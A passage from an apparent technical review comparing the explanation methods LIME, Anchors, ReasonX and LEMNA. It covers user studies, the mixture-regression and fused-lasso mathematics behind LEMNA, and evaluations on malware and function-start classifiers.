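| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
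| Adult, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Anchors gave much higher precision in four of the six rows. For the first picture, students with LIME did worse than students with no explanation, who reached 61.5%. LIME gave slightly higher precision on rearrest after one explanation and on Adult after two. Those two differences are too small to mean much in a group of 26, but the students with LIME also answered more questions.

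Multiplying precision by coverage gives the rough share of all questions that the students got right. After two explanations on Adult, this share was about 71% with LIME and 54% with anchors. Both groups got about 8% of the questions wrong, so LIME was more useful there. The students with LIME got more questions right in every row of the table, but they usually made many more mistakes too. After one explanation on Adult, they got about 28% of the questions wrong, while the students with anchors got none wrong. Anchors therefore suit people for whom a wrong guess is much worse than no guess.

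Students were also faster with anchors in every row. Some of the time saved may come from questions where the student only had to notice that a condition failed. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights.

### When people must answer every question

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took away the option of not answering, because it favours explanations that apply to very few inputs. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. The models classified film reviews and the people in Adult. There were two kinds of test:

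- **Forward test.** Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeat their predictions for the same new inputs.
- **Counterfactual test.** Participants see an input and the model's prediction, and say what the model will predict for an altered version. They do this once without and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

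In both tests, the change in accuracy between the two rounds measures how much the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which kept participants from succeeding by guessing the true label.

On Adult, accuracy was about 71% before the explanations. LIME raised it by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8, and Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which could be chance. On the film reviews, accuracy started at about 63%. LIME added 1.0 point and Anchors 1.7, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test rather than by dataset, Anchors added 0.9 points in the forward test and 5.7 in the counterfactual test, both within the margin of error.

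These results are good evidence that LIME helps people with tabular data, but weaker evidence that it is better than Anchors, because the margins of error are wide and overlap. Hase and Bansal also showed the same fixed examples for every method. They note that LIME and Anchors might do better in the forward test if the examples were chosen to cover more inputs.

Forcing users to answer puts anchors at a disadvantage, because users have to guess whenever the rule does not apply. In one example, the model labelled a film review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, and participants had to say whether the label would change. The anchor could not help them because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". LIME was no more helpful, since it gave five words tiny weights, although changing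 three of them turned the prediction negative. After seeing an explanation from one of the methods, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME scored 5.4 on Adult and 4.8 on the reviews, and Anchors scored 5.0 and 3.9. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer correctly. So although 21 of 26 students preferred anchors in 2018, that is not a reliable sign that anchors helped them more.

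*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the forward test with a trained program in place of people. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the model's output correctly 94% of the time with LIME, 89% with Anchors and 82% with no explanation. The order was the same for people, who scored 82%, 76% and 71%. But the program had an advantage because it received the explanation of each input it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had withheld those explanations from people because LIME's output usually gives the answer away.

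### When people want to know which features mattered

Anchors did worst in a larger and more recent study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which divided 438 people, mostly non-experts, among six kinds of explanation display. Everyone saw the same seven loan recommendations from a model trained on the Adult dataset. For each one, they said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME, 39.7 and 38.7 for two kinds of SHAP plot, and 23.0 for Anchors.

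Two of the three questions ask for information that LIME and SHAP display directly and an anchor leaves out. None of the three asks when the prediction would stay the same, which is what an anchor is meant to show. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the type of information in a display may affect comprehension. Their result does show that a rule is a poor substitute for weights when people need the weights.

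One such need is finding bias. The model in this study recommended loans to 24% of the men in a test set and 1.4% of the women. People who saw LIME explanations perceived more bias than people who saw Anchors explanations (an average score of 14.2 against 11.9) and trusted the model a little less (50.2 against 53.9). An anchor can expose bias when a feature such as race or sex appears in the rule, as in the rearrest example, but if the rule omits the feature, the reader does not learn how much that feature affected the prediction.

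The same difference appears in text classifiers that are simple enough to check by hand. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies Anchors and LIME to a classifier where either "good" alone or "not" and "bad" together are enough for a positive label. The anchor was "good" alone, while LIME gave all three words positive weights, with the largest on "good". In a logistic model where "good" counted strongly for a positive label and "love" weakly against it, the anchor was again "good", and LIME also showed the negative weight of "love".

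Anchors can also omit a necessary word that is repeated often. LIME avoids this because it deletes all occurrences of a word together, which keeps the word's weight from depending on how often it occurs.

Lopardo and Garreau then compared the words each method picked with the same number of words that contributed most to a logistic model's score. The average Jaccard similarity for Anchors was 0.67 on one set of restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDB film reviews. LIME performed better and was faster, averaging 0.7 seconds per film review against 34 seconds for Anchors. The measure suits LIME, since an anchor only has to be sufficient for the prediction and need not contain the most important words.

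Anchors still have the advantage of being short. In *ProfileXAI* (2025), which adapts explanations to different kinds of user, anchors used three or four of the 13 or 16 features, while SHAP's explanations used about eight. But anchors had the lowest average rating, less than 0.1 points below LIME's.

### Rules from a decision tree

Someone who wants a rule can also get one without Anchors. *ReasonX* describes a tool of the same name that trains one small decision tree to imitate the whole classifier. To explain a prediction, the tool follows the input down the tree and returns the conditions on that branch. Its developers, State, Ruggieri and Turini, compared its rules with anchors on 100 test inputs from Adult. In their table, depth is the largest number of splits on any branch of the tree.

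| Method | Required precision | Inputs with a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100% | 1.72 | 0.893 | 0.225 | 0.294 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 0.015 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.90 | 76% | 2.97 | 0.974 | 0.645 | 0.009 |
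| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 4.17 | 0.967 | 0.511 | 0.016 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.90 | 81% | 4.06 | 0.985 | 0.567 | 0.011 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.00 | 0.988 | 0.602 | 0.010 |

The tree's rules were longer than the anchors, but they were more precise, covered two to four times as many people and were about 20 to 30 times faster to generate. Anchors also fell slightly short of the required precision at the two stricter settings.

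The comparison favors ReasonX in some ways. ReasonX gave no rule for 8% to 30% of the inputs, because its tree disagreed with the classifier or was not confident enough, while Anchors always returned one. The averages for ReasonX therefore leave out its hardest cases, which is also why its coverage rises as the required precision goes up. The run times exclude setting up the tool. A tree makes more sense for an auditor explaining thousands of predictions than for someone explaining just one, and only if it imitates the classifier well. These trees agreed with the classifier on 92% to 95% of inputs.

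ReasonX can also search the tree for counterfactuals, and it was faster than DiCE in most settings. When race and sex had to stay fixed, DiCE took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds to find two to five counterfactuals. ReasonX took 0.05 to 0.26 seconds when it minimised the total change to the input, and 0.19 to 2.1 seconds when it minimised the largest change to any one feature. With no constraints, DiCE took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, while ReasonX took at most 0.3 seconds when minimising the total change and 0.2 to 0.8 seconds when minimising the largest change.

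The nearest counterfactual from ReasonX was also much closer to the original. The total change averaged 0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for DiCE, where moving one feature across its whole range counts as 1. But ReasonX measures distance to the tree's decision boundary, which only approximates the classifier's, so a counterfactual valid for the tree may not be valid for the classifier.

### Long, narrow and conflicting rules

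Anchors become long and narrow near the decision boundary. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found a nine-condition rule for a man in the Adult dataset whom the model only just predicted to earn more than $50,000. It covers only people who are aged 29 to 37, white, male, married, husbands, high-school graduates and blue-collar workers, live in the United States, and have low capital losses. It leaves out only his type of employer, his working hours and his lack of capital gains. Almost any change to this man's data would flip the prediction, so a rule can reach a precision of 0.95 only by fixing nearly everything about him, and very few other people meet all nine conditions.

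Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME may be preferable in such a case. Its weights can show which features pull the prediction up and which pull it down, and these almost balance near the boundary. However, a user may still apply those weights to people for whom they are wrong.

Predictions of a rare class can have the same problem. Suppose the model gives the rare label to only 1% of the perturbed copies. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.01, and the search has to add conditions until precision reaches 0.95. The final rule's coverage cannot be much more than 1%, because at least 95% of the copies that satisfy it must have the rare label.

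The bins that Anchors uses for numbers can also make its rules longer. One of the loan anchors requires a credit score between 649 and 699. If a model changed its decision at 670, no condition based on that bin could express this, and the search would have to compensate with conditions on other features. A decision tree chooses its own cut-off points, which may partly explain why the rules from ReasonX were both broader and more precise. LIME's usual display for tables also puts numbers into bins, so binning is not a reason to prefer it.

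Conflicts between anchors are common enough to matter to someone who collects many of them. In 2025, Siala and colleagues repeated the 2018 set-up with the same three data sets and four kinds of model, and generated anchors for the whole validation set. For each of the 12 combinations of data set and model, between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of anchors with different predictions conflicted. The longest anchor for each combination had 12 to 17 conditions.

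Logistic regression had the highest share of conflicts on all three data sets, and random forests had the lowest on two. Siala and colleagues observed that more accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts. They ruled out contradictory values of a single feature but not impossible combinations of features, so some conflicts may involve people who could not exist.

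## How does LEMNA work, and what does it assume?

LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) ranks features as LIME does, by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) replaced LIME's simple model with a different one because they thought LIME's was badly suited to security classifiers. LEMNA is a black-box method, which is useful in security because analysts often work with pre-trained models whose parameters they can't see.

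Guo and colleagues built LEMNA for two classifiers. The first finds where each function begins in the bytes of a compiled program, which analysts need to know when they turn machine code back into readable instructions. It is a recurrent neural network that processes the bytes one at a time, in both directions, and carries information along as it goes. The second is an ordinary feed-forward network that labels PDF files as malicious or harmless from 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers in the file.

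### Why one linear model may not be enough

LIME assumes that the classifier is roughly linear near the input. Guo and colleagues argue that in most complex networks the linear region is very small, so many of the perturbed copies fall outside it. This is likely with byte sequences, because a copy that has lost half of its 200 bytes is very different from the original program.

LIME's linear model also treats features as independent, because each one adds the same amount to the prediction regardless of the others. In code, the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. The byte 31 (in hexadecimal) begins an instruction that is common in the middle of functions, but the three bytes 31 ed 5e open a utility function called _start. The recurrent network marked 31 as a function start in that context, and LEMNA attributed the decision to ed 5e. A linear model has to give 31 the same weight in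 both cases.

### Fitting several linear models at once

LEMNA explains a prediction for an input $x$ as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of $x$, each with a random subset of features set to zero.
2. Send each copy $z_i$ to the classifier and record the probability $y_i$ of the class in question.
3. Fit a mixture of $K$ linear models to these results.
4. Pick the linear model that best approximates the classifier at $x$.
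5. Rank the features by that model's coefficients and show the top few.

The mixture in step 3 has the form

$$y_i\sim\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,N(\beta_kz_i,\sigma_k^2).$$

Each copy's output comes from one of $K$ components. Component $k$ predicts $\beta_kz_i$, with normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of copies that belong to it. Unlike LIME, LEMNA doesn't give more weight to copies closer to the original.

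Nobody knows beforehand which copy belongs to which component, so LEMNA uses expectation maximisation. This algorithm starts from guessed parameters and alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates the probability that copy $i$ belongs to component $k$:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,N(y_i\mid\beta_kz_i,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_l\,N(y_i\mid\beta_lz_i,\sigma_l^2)}.$$

This probability is high when the component's prediction is close to the classifier's actual output $y_i$. The M-step then updates the components. With $n_k=\sum_ir_{ik}$, it sets

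$$\pi_k=\frac{n_k}{N},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_ir_{ik}(y_i-\beta_kz_i)^2,$$

and it refits the coefficients $\beta_k$ by least squares to the copies assigned to component $k$, subject to

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}|\le S,$$

where $M$ is the number of features. The two steps repeat until the components stop changing.

The limit $S$ is a version of the fused lasso, which Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues designed for features with a meaningful order in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso* (2005). It encourages neighbouring features to share a coefficient. The original fused lasso also penalises the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. LEMNA omits this penalty, so its explanations are short only because it cuts off the ranking after the first few features.

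If there are more than two classes, LEMNA fits a separate binary mixture for each. Each binary mixture has $K(2+M)$ parameters, while a single mixture for all classes would have many more and would need more copies to estimate them.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, wrote their own version of LEMNA and used somewhat different settings:

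| Version and data | Copies $N$ | Components $K$ | Limit $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, bytes | 500 | 6 | 0.0001 |
| Guo and colleagues, PDF features | 500 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Warnecke and colleagues, sequences | 500 | 3 | 0.001 |
| Warnecke and colleagues, feature tables | 500 | 3 | 10,000 |

Guo and colleagues found that their results for the function-start detector hardly changed when they used 300 copies, four components or a limit of 0.001. Generating an explanation took about ten seconds.

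### Finding the start of a function

Suppose the program contains the bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c. The network receives them as the decimal numbers 144, 144, 144, 144, 131, 236 and 76, and estimates the probability that each byte starts a function. The probability is 0.99 for 83 and 0.01 for every other byte.

Each explanation covers one of these positions. LEMNA sets random bytes to zero, records how the probability at the byte 83 changes, and fits the mixture to those probabilities. It ranks the byte 90 before the function start as the most important to the detection.

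The answer makes sense to an expert. The byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers often insert a run of them before a function so that the function begins at a convenient memory address. The bytes 83 ec 4c are also typical of a function's opening, since they reserve memory for its variables. LEMNA therefore suggests that the network has learned a rule that analysts already use. LEMNA can also show why the network made a mistake. In one case, the network marked a false start after the byte c3, which usually ends a function, because the compiler had placed this c3 in the middle of a function.

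The fused lasso suits the padding because four identical bytes in a row serve the same purpose and should have similar coefficients. But it also limits the difference between the coefficients for 90 and 83, even though the boundary between two functions lies between them.

### The average of the lines is still a line

Guo and colleagues describe the mixture as a way to approximate a curved decision boundary. Whether it does so depends on how it makes predictions. If it averages over its components, the prediction for a copy $z$ is

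$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid z]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\beta_kz=\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\beta_k\Bigr)z.$$

The weights $\pi_k$ are the same for every $z$, so the expression in brackets is a single list of coefficients, and the average prediction is linear however many components there are. Its squared error on the copies used for fitting cannot be lower than that of ordinary least squares, which finds the linear function with the lowest squared error on those copies.

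The mixture can describe something non-linear only by assigning different copies to different components. For example, the loan rule $x_1x_2$ requires both a steady income and low debt. A component with coefficients (0, 0) fits the three kinds of refused applicant, and one with coefficients (½, ½) fits the approved applicant. If the fitting errors are small and equal in both components, the weights settle at ⅔ and ⅓. Assigning each applicant to the component that fits best gives four correct predictions. The weighted average of the components, $(x_1+x_2)/6$, gives the approved applicant ⅓ instead of 1.

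However, the assignment uses the classifier's output. Nothing in the mixture links the input (1, 1) to the second component except the bank's approval. If the bank had refused this applicant, the same mixture would have assigned them to the first component and again predicted the decision correctly. A related model, the mixture of experts, makes the weights depend on the input, so unlike LEMNA it can choose a component from the input alone. LEMNA's fitted mixture doesn't divide the input space into regions, and the copies that belong to a component may be scattered, although Guo and colleagues draw the mixture as a polygon around a curved region, with one component for each side.

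The LEMNA paper says that the estimate follows the mixture formula, and its appendix covers the fitting, but it doesn't specify which component, or combination of components, produces the estimate. *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper with the same first author, describes this step more clearly for a similar mixture. It assigns each sample to one component and uses that component's coefficients, assuming that one component is enough near the sample. Where that assumption fails, it suggests combining the coefficients of several components.

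*Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, the guide to the released code for both papers, calls the approach "piece-wise linear", which also fits assigning $x$ to one component better than averaging the components. If LEMNA works this way, its prediction at $x$ comes from a component chosen because it matches an output LEMNA was already given. A small error at $x$ is then partly a result of that choice, so it is weaker evidence that the component describes the classifier's behaviour around $x$.

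The guide gives another reason to doubt the function-start example. Its overview lists LEMNA as a mixture regression with fused lasso, but its description of the LEMNA folder mentions only "Fused LASSO regression". A single fused lasso regression would be linear regardless of how it made its predictions.

For the PDF classifier, the guide offers a different model, a Dirichlet process mixture, in which the data determine how many of the available components are used. The code fits it to a group of real files rather than to altered copies of one file. This may explain why, for one malicious file in the LEMNA paper, three of the five most important features have the value zero. Setting features to zero cannot change those three, so copies made that way would contain no information about their coefficients.

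### What the limit does to the ranking

The fused-lasso limit applies to the sum of all the differences between neighbours, so it also restricts features that are far apart. For any two features $i<j$,

$$|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{ki}|\le\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}|\beta_{km}-\beta_{k(m-1)}|\le S.$$

With $S=0.0001$, no two coefficients in a component can differ by more than 0.0001, so the ranking of up to 200 bytes depends entirely on differences that small. A block of important bytes in the middle of a sequence counts toward the limit twice, once where the coefficients rise and once where they fall, so it can be at most 0.00005 above the bytes on both sides. If there are two equally raised blocks, each can be at most 0.000025 above the bytes around it.

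How much this matters depends on how the linear models represent a byte. Suppose they only record whether a byte is present, as LIME does with words. If two copies of a 200-byte sequence keep the same number of bytes, each can keep at most 100 that the other drops, so a component's predictions for them differ by no more than 0.01. Such a component would predict almost the same value for a copy with the padding as for one without it.

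The gaps matter more because the network receives decimal values. A difference of 0.0001 in the coefficient of a 90 (decimal 144) changes the prediction by 0.0144. Such a gap is also large relative to the coefficients themselves. If the 200 values add up to 20,000, a shared coefficient of 0.00005 is enough for a prediction of 1.

A component is still restricted when it uses decimal values. If its prediction for that sequence is 0.99, the average coefficient, weighted by the byte values, must be about 0.00005, because the formula has no constant term. No coefficient can be higher than about 0.00015, so removing four padding bytes lowers the prediction by less than 0.1. If the network's probability falls from 0.99 to almost zero without the padding, this component cannot reproduce that. Another component has to fit the copies without padding, and LEMNA doesn't show that component to the user.

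When the coefficients are close together compared with their distance from zero, almost every feature looks important. Warnecke and colleagues found explanations of this kind in 2019. They scaled the scores for a malicious Android app to lie between −1 and 1 and counted the features above 0.2. There were 14 with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA, far too many for an analyst to examine by hand. LEMNA also gave high scores to a large share of the tokens (words and symbols) in a system that detects vulnerabilities in source code. They attribute this to the fused lasso.

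For PDF files, the limit of 10,000 is instead too high to have any practical effect. The features are 0 or 1 and the outputs are probabilities, so coefficients with a size of around 1 are enough. Even if each of the 134 pairs of neighbouring coefficients differed by 2, the differences would add up to only 268. LEMNA also has no penalty on the size of the coefficients, so they are effectively unconstrained.

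The 500 copies are too few to estimate 810 coefficients, 135 for each of the six components. If each copy belongs to one component, at least three of the six have fewer copies than coefficients. Many sets of coefficients then fit such a component's copies equally well, so the ranking depends partly on which set the software returns.

### When neighbouring features belong together

The fused lasso makes sense when the order of the features carries information. *Fused lasso* (Breheny, 2025) gives measurements over time, positions in space and spectra as examples. In a time series, two readings taken a second apart often reflect the same event. In machine code, several neighbouring bytes make up one instruction, and an explanation that highlights the whole instruction is easier to read than one that picks out a single byte.

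Neighbouring bytes do not always matter equally. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the byte 04 was among the most important features. It is the last byte of an instruction that fetches a function's first argument, and it specifies where in memory the argument is. If the byte were different, the instruction would not necessarily indicate a function start. A single byte like this should have a higher coefficient than the bytes on either side, but the fused lasso discourages such differences between neighbours.

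Giving two features the same coefficient doesn't make the effect of one depend on the other. Guo and colleagues illustrate the grouping with a negative review of a vacuum cleaner, where LEMNA should highlight "not worth the price" rather than just "not". If the four words have the same negative coefficient, "worth the price" keeps three quarters of the negative weight when "not" is missing, although the phrase is now positive. The grouping makes the explanation more readable, but only the mixture of regressions can represent the interaction, by assigning copies of the review with and without "not" to different components.

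The assumption that adjacent features contribute similarly holds less clearly for network traffic. A connection record has a fixed structure, but adjacent fields may describe unrelated things. Wei, Li and colleagues question the assumption for such data in *xNIDS*, which presents a method for explaining systems that detect network intrusions. An alternative is to decide which fields belong together and apply a penalty to each group, wherever its members appear in the record.

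In most feature tables, the order is arbitrary. The 135 PDF features, for example, include counts of JavaScript markers and properties of the document's title, which have no natural order. If the limit $S$ is small enough to have an effect, moving a column could change the explanation, even for the same classifier and file. Guo and colleagues avoid this by setting $S$ so high that it has no effect. Breheny mentions the option of clustering the features and placing related ones next to each other, but the explanation would then also depend on the clustering.

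## Does LEMNA explain security models better than its rivals?

LEMNA did far better than LIME in the tests that Guo and colleagues published with it in 2018. A year later, Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME's explanations were more accurate than LEMNA's on all four security systems they tested, including a rebuilt version of the PDF classifier from the LEMNA paper. LEMNA also came last among five explainers in a 2020 test on Android malware, but in 2026 it beat LIME on two measures.

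### The 2018 tests

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on the PDF malware classifier and on four versions of the function-start detector, one for each compiler optimisation level from O0 (none) to O3. They compared LEMNA with LIME and a baseline that picked features at random. LIME and LEMNA each used 500 perturbed copies of each input.

The first measure was surrogate error, the gap between the classifier's probability for an input and the surrogate's estimate of it. The table gives the root mean square error over the test inputs.

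| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Function start, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| Function start, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| Function start, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| Function start, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 |

LIME's error was 8 to 17 times as large as LEMNA's for the function-start detectors, but only 4.5 times as large for PDF files. Guo and colleagues describe LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller than LIME's, which is roughly right for the function-start detectors but overstates the difference for PDF files.

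Surrogate error is also weak evidence of an explanation's quality, because a constant equal to the classifier's output would have no error but explain nothing.

The other tests used the selected features themselves:

- **Deduction.** Set the top features of the input to zero. If they mattered, the label should change.
- **Augmentation.** Copy the values of the top features into a random input from the other class. If they mattered, that input should take on the first one's label.
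- **Synthetic.** Keep the top features and give all the others random values. If the top features were enough, the label should stay the same.

In the deduction test, when only five of up to 200 bytes were set to zero, at most 25% of the inputs to the function-start detectors kept their label, and with 35 bytes set to zero, almost none did. In the augmentation test on PDF files, copying five features gave 75% of the files the other label. In the synthetic test, five features were enough to keep the label in 85% to 90% of cases. With 25 features on the O0 detector, 5.8% of inputs kept their label in the deduction test, 93.9% took the new label in the augmentation test, and 98.0% kept their label in the synthetic test.

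LIME and random selection did much worse than LEMNA in all three tests. On the PDF classifier, LIME was no better than random selection. Guo and colleagues think this is because most PDF features are zero in any one file, which makes the decision boundary too jagged for a single linear model.

They left SHAP out of these comparisons. A footnote says that SHAP was very slow and performed worse than LIME, but gives no figures.

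### Repairing a classifier with its explanations

Guo and colleagues also used LEMNA to correct mistakes. In one program, the O0 detector missed a function that began right after the bytes 50 fd. These bytes belong to a jump instruction that almost always appears in the middle of a function, and LEMNA ranked them as the main reason for the miss. They added copies of the sequence to the training data with random values in place of 50 fd, so that the network would rely less on those bytes and more on the bytes that begin the function.

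For every error, they added between 2 and 15 copies with the five most misleading features replaced. Then they retrained each classifier.

| Classifier | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function start, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function start, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function start, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function start, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
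| PDF malware | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Errors fell for all five classifiers, but they were already rare given the size of the test sets (4 to 5 million bytes for each function-start detector and 3,000 PDF files). Guo and colleagues also appear to have built the new training samples from the same test-set errors that the table counts. If so, part of the gain comes from training on the test data. They give no results for samples built from LIME's features or from random ones, so the table does not show how much of the improvement was due to LEMNA.

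### The 2019 comparison

Warnecke and colleagues had no method of their own in their comparison. They rebuilt four published security systems, all of them neural networks:

- **Drebin+** detects Android malware from thousands of features, such as the permissions an app requests.
- **Mimicus+** is the 2018 PDF classifier, with the same 135 features.
- **Damd** detects Android malware from an app's raw instructions, of which there can be more than 500,000.
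- **VulDeePecker** looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of source code up to 50 tokens long.

They measured what they call descriptive accuracy by removing the top-ranked features one after another and recording the classifier's remaining score for the original class. A good ranking makes the score drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. They measured sparsity by how many features the explainer scored close to zero, since an analyst can check only a few features by hand. For stability, they ran each explainer three times on the same inputs and calculated the share of top features that two runs had in common.

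The table shows averages over the four systems. "Gradients" is a simple white-box method that scores each feature by how fast the output changes as the feature changes.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
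| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | under 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | under 0.1 |

LEMNA did worse than LIME on every measure in the table, and in descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability it did worse on each of the four systems. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA scored 0.764 in descriptive accuracy and LIME 0.571 (lower is better), even though VulDeePecker is a recurrent network that reads tokens in order, which should have suited LEMNA. This was LIME's best showing, about level with Integrated Gradients at 0.574.

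LEMNA beat SHAP in descriptive accuracy on average and on three of the four systems. SHAP was less accurate than LIME on all four, which agrees with the 2018 footnote.

Most of LEMNA's average run time comes from Damd, where it took 690 seconds per app. On the other three systems it took between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds for LIME. These times exclude making the perturbed copies and sending them to the classifier.

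On Damd, removing the features that the black-box methods ranked as most relevant had little effect on the classifier's score. Descriptive accuracy was 0.919 for LIME, 0.983 for LEMNA and 0.966 for SHAP, compared with about 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and LRP. These two white-box methods were also useful to an analyst. For every app in the GoldDream malware family, they picked out the same sequence of instructions, which belongs to code that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

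The three black-box methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, also failed to explain some inputs. A surrogate can learn what separates two classes only if the model assigns some of the perturbed copies to the other class. Setting features to zero often makes a malicious app look harmless, but rarely the reverse. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least 5% of the copies should change class for a usable explanation. Only about a third of the harmless apps in Drebin+ and fewer than 3% of those in Damd met this condition. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. An analyst may therefore get no explanation of why a detector let an app through.

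Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for security systems. For analysts who have only black-box access, they recommend LIME or model stealing. In model stealing, the analyst trains a new network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, then applies a white-box method to that network. This requires a practically unlimited number of queries to the classifier. In their test, the top ten features from the copied networks matched those from the original network about 70% of the time for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+.

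### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Warnecke and colleagues did not test a function-start detector, which gave LEMNA its best results in 2018. But the studies also disagree on the PDF classifier, which both teams used. In 2018, LIME did no better than random selection on it. Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME beat LEMNA, with a descriptive accuracy score of 0.257 against 0.405 (lower is better).

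The use of different measures explains less of the conflict between the studies' results than one might expect. The 2018 deduction test and descriptive accuracy both set the top features to zero. The deduction test counts how many labels change, while descriptive accuracy tracks the score, but a ranking that does well on one should usually do well on the other. The augmentation test differs more because it can reward features that are absent from the original file. Copying a zero into another file removes something from that file and may change its label. This could have helped LEMNA with PDF files, where some of its top features had the value zero. But LEMNA also scored best on the deduction test, where such features don't help because they are already zero.

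The later implementation of LEMNA also used three linear components instead of six, but that alone is unlikely to have reversed the result, since four did almost as well as six on the O0 detector. Guo and colleagues did not report results for three components, or for the PDF classifier with fewer than six.

A bigger difference may be how the two teams fitted the mixture for PDF files. The code released with LEMNA fits it to a group of real files, while Warnecke and colleagues fitted it to perturbed copies of one file, as the LEMNA paper describes. The two versions of LIME may also have differed in quality. The earlier version, which ranked PDF features no better than chance, may have had unsuitable settings, since the later version did well on the same kind of data.

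### LEMNA and Anchors on Android malware

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchors and LORE on classifiers of Android apps. LORE returns rules, as Anchors does, but takes them from a small decision tree trained on perturbed copies of the input. The apps came from five malware collections and from Google Play. The classifiers used 295 yes-or-no features, mostly whether an app calls a certain system function or asks for a certain permission. One task was to tell malware from harmless apps, and the other was to assign malware to its family, a group of programs with the same malicious behaviour.

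The five explainers rarely agreed. The average similarity between their feature lists for the same app and classifier was below 0.3, where 1 means identical lists. For one malicious app, LIME counted permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

The anchor for that app had seven conditions. Two were suspicious: the app reads the phone's subscriber number and has permission to check the phone's state. The other five were that the app does not call certain functions for windows, menus and web pages. Such conditions can make a rule precise because they exclude many ordinary apps, but they give an analyst little to investigate.

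Fan and colleagues scored the explainers on three properties, mainly with random forests (large collections of decision trees):

- **Stability.** They trained four almost identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations of the same app. This is a stricter test than repeated runs on one model, because the model also changes slightly.
- **Robustness.** They took the average similarity between explanations of apps in the same predicted family and subtracted the average similarity between explanations of apps in different families.
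- **Effectiveness.** They reversed the values of the top features and checked whether the label changed.

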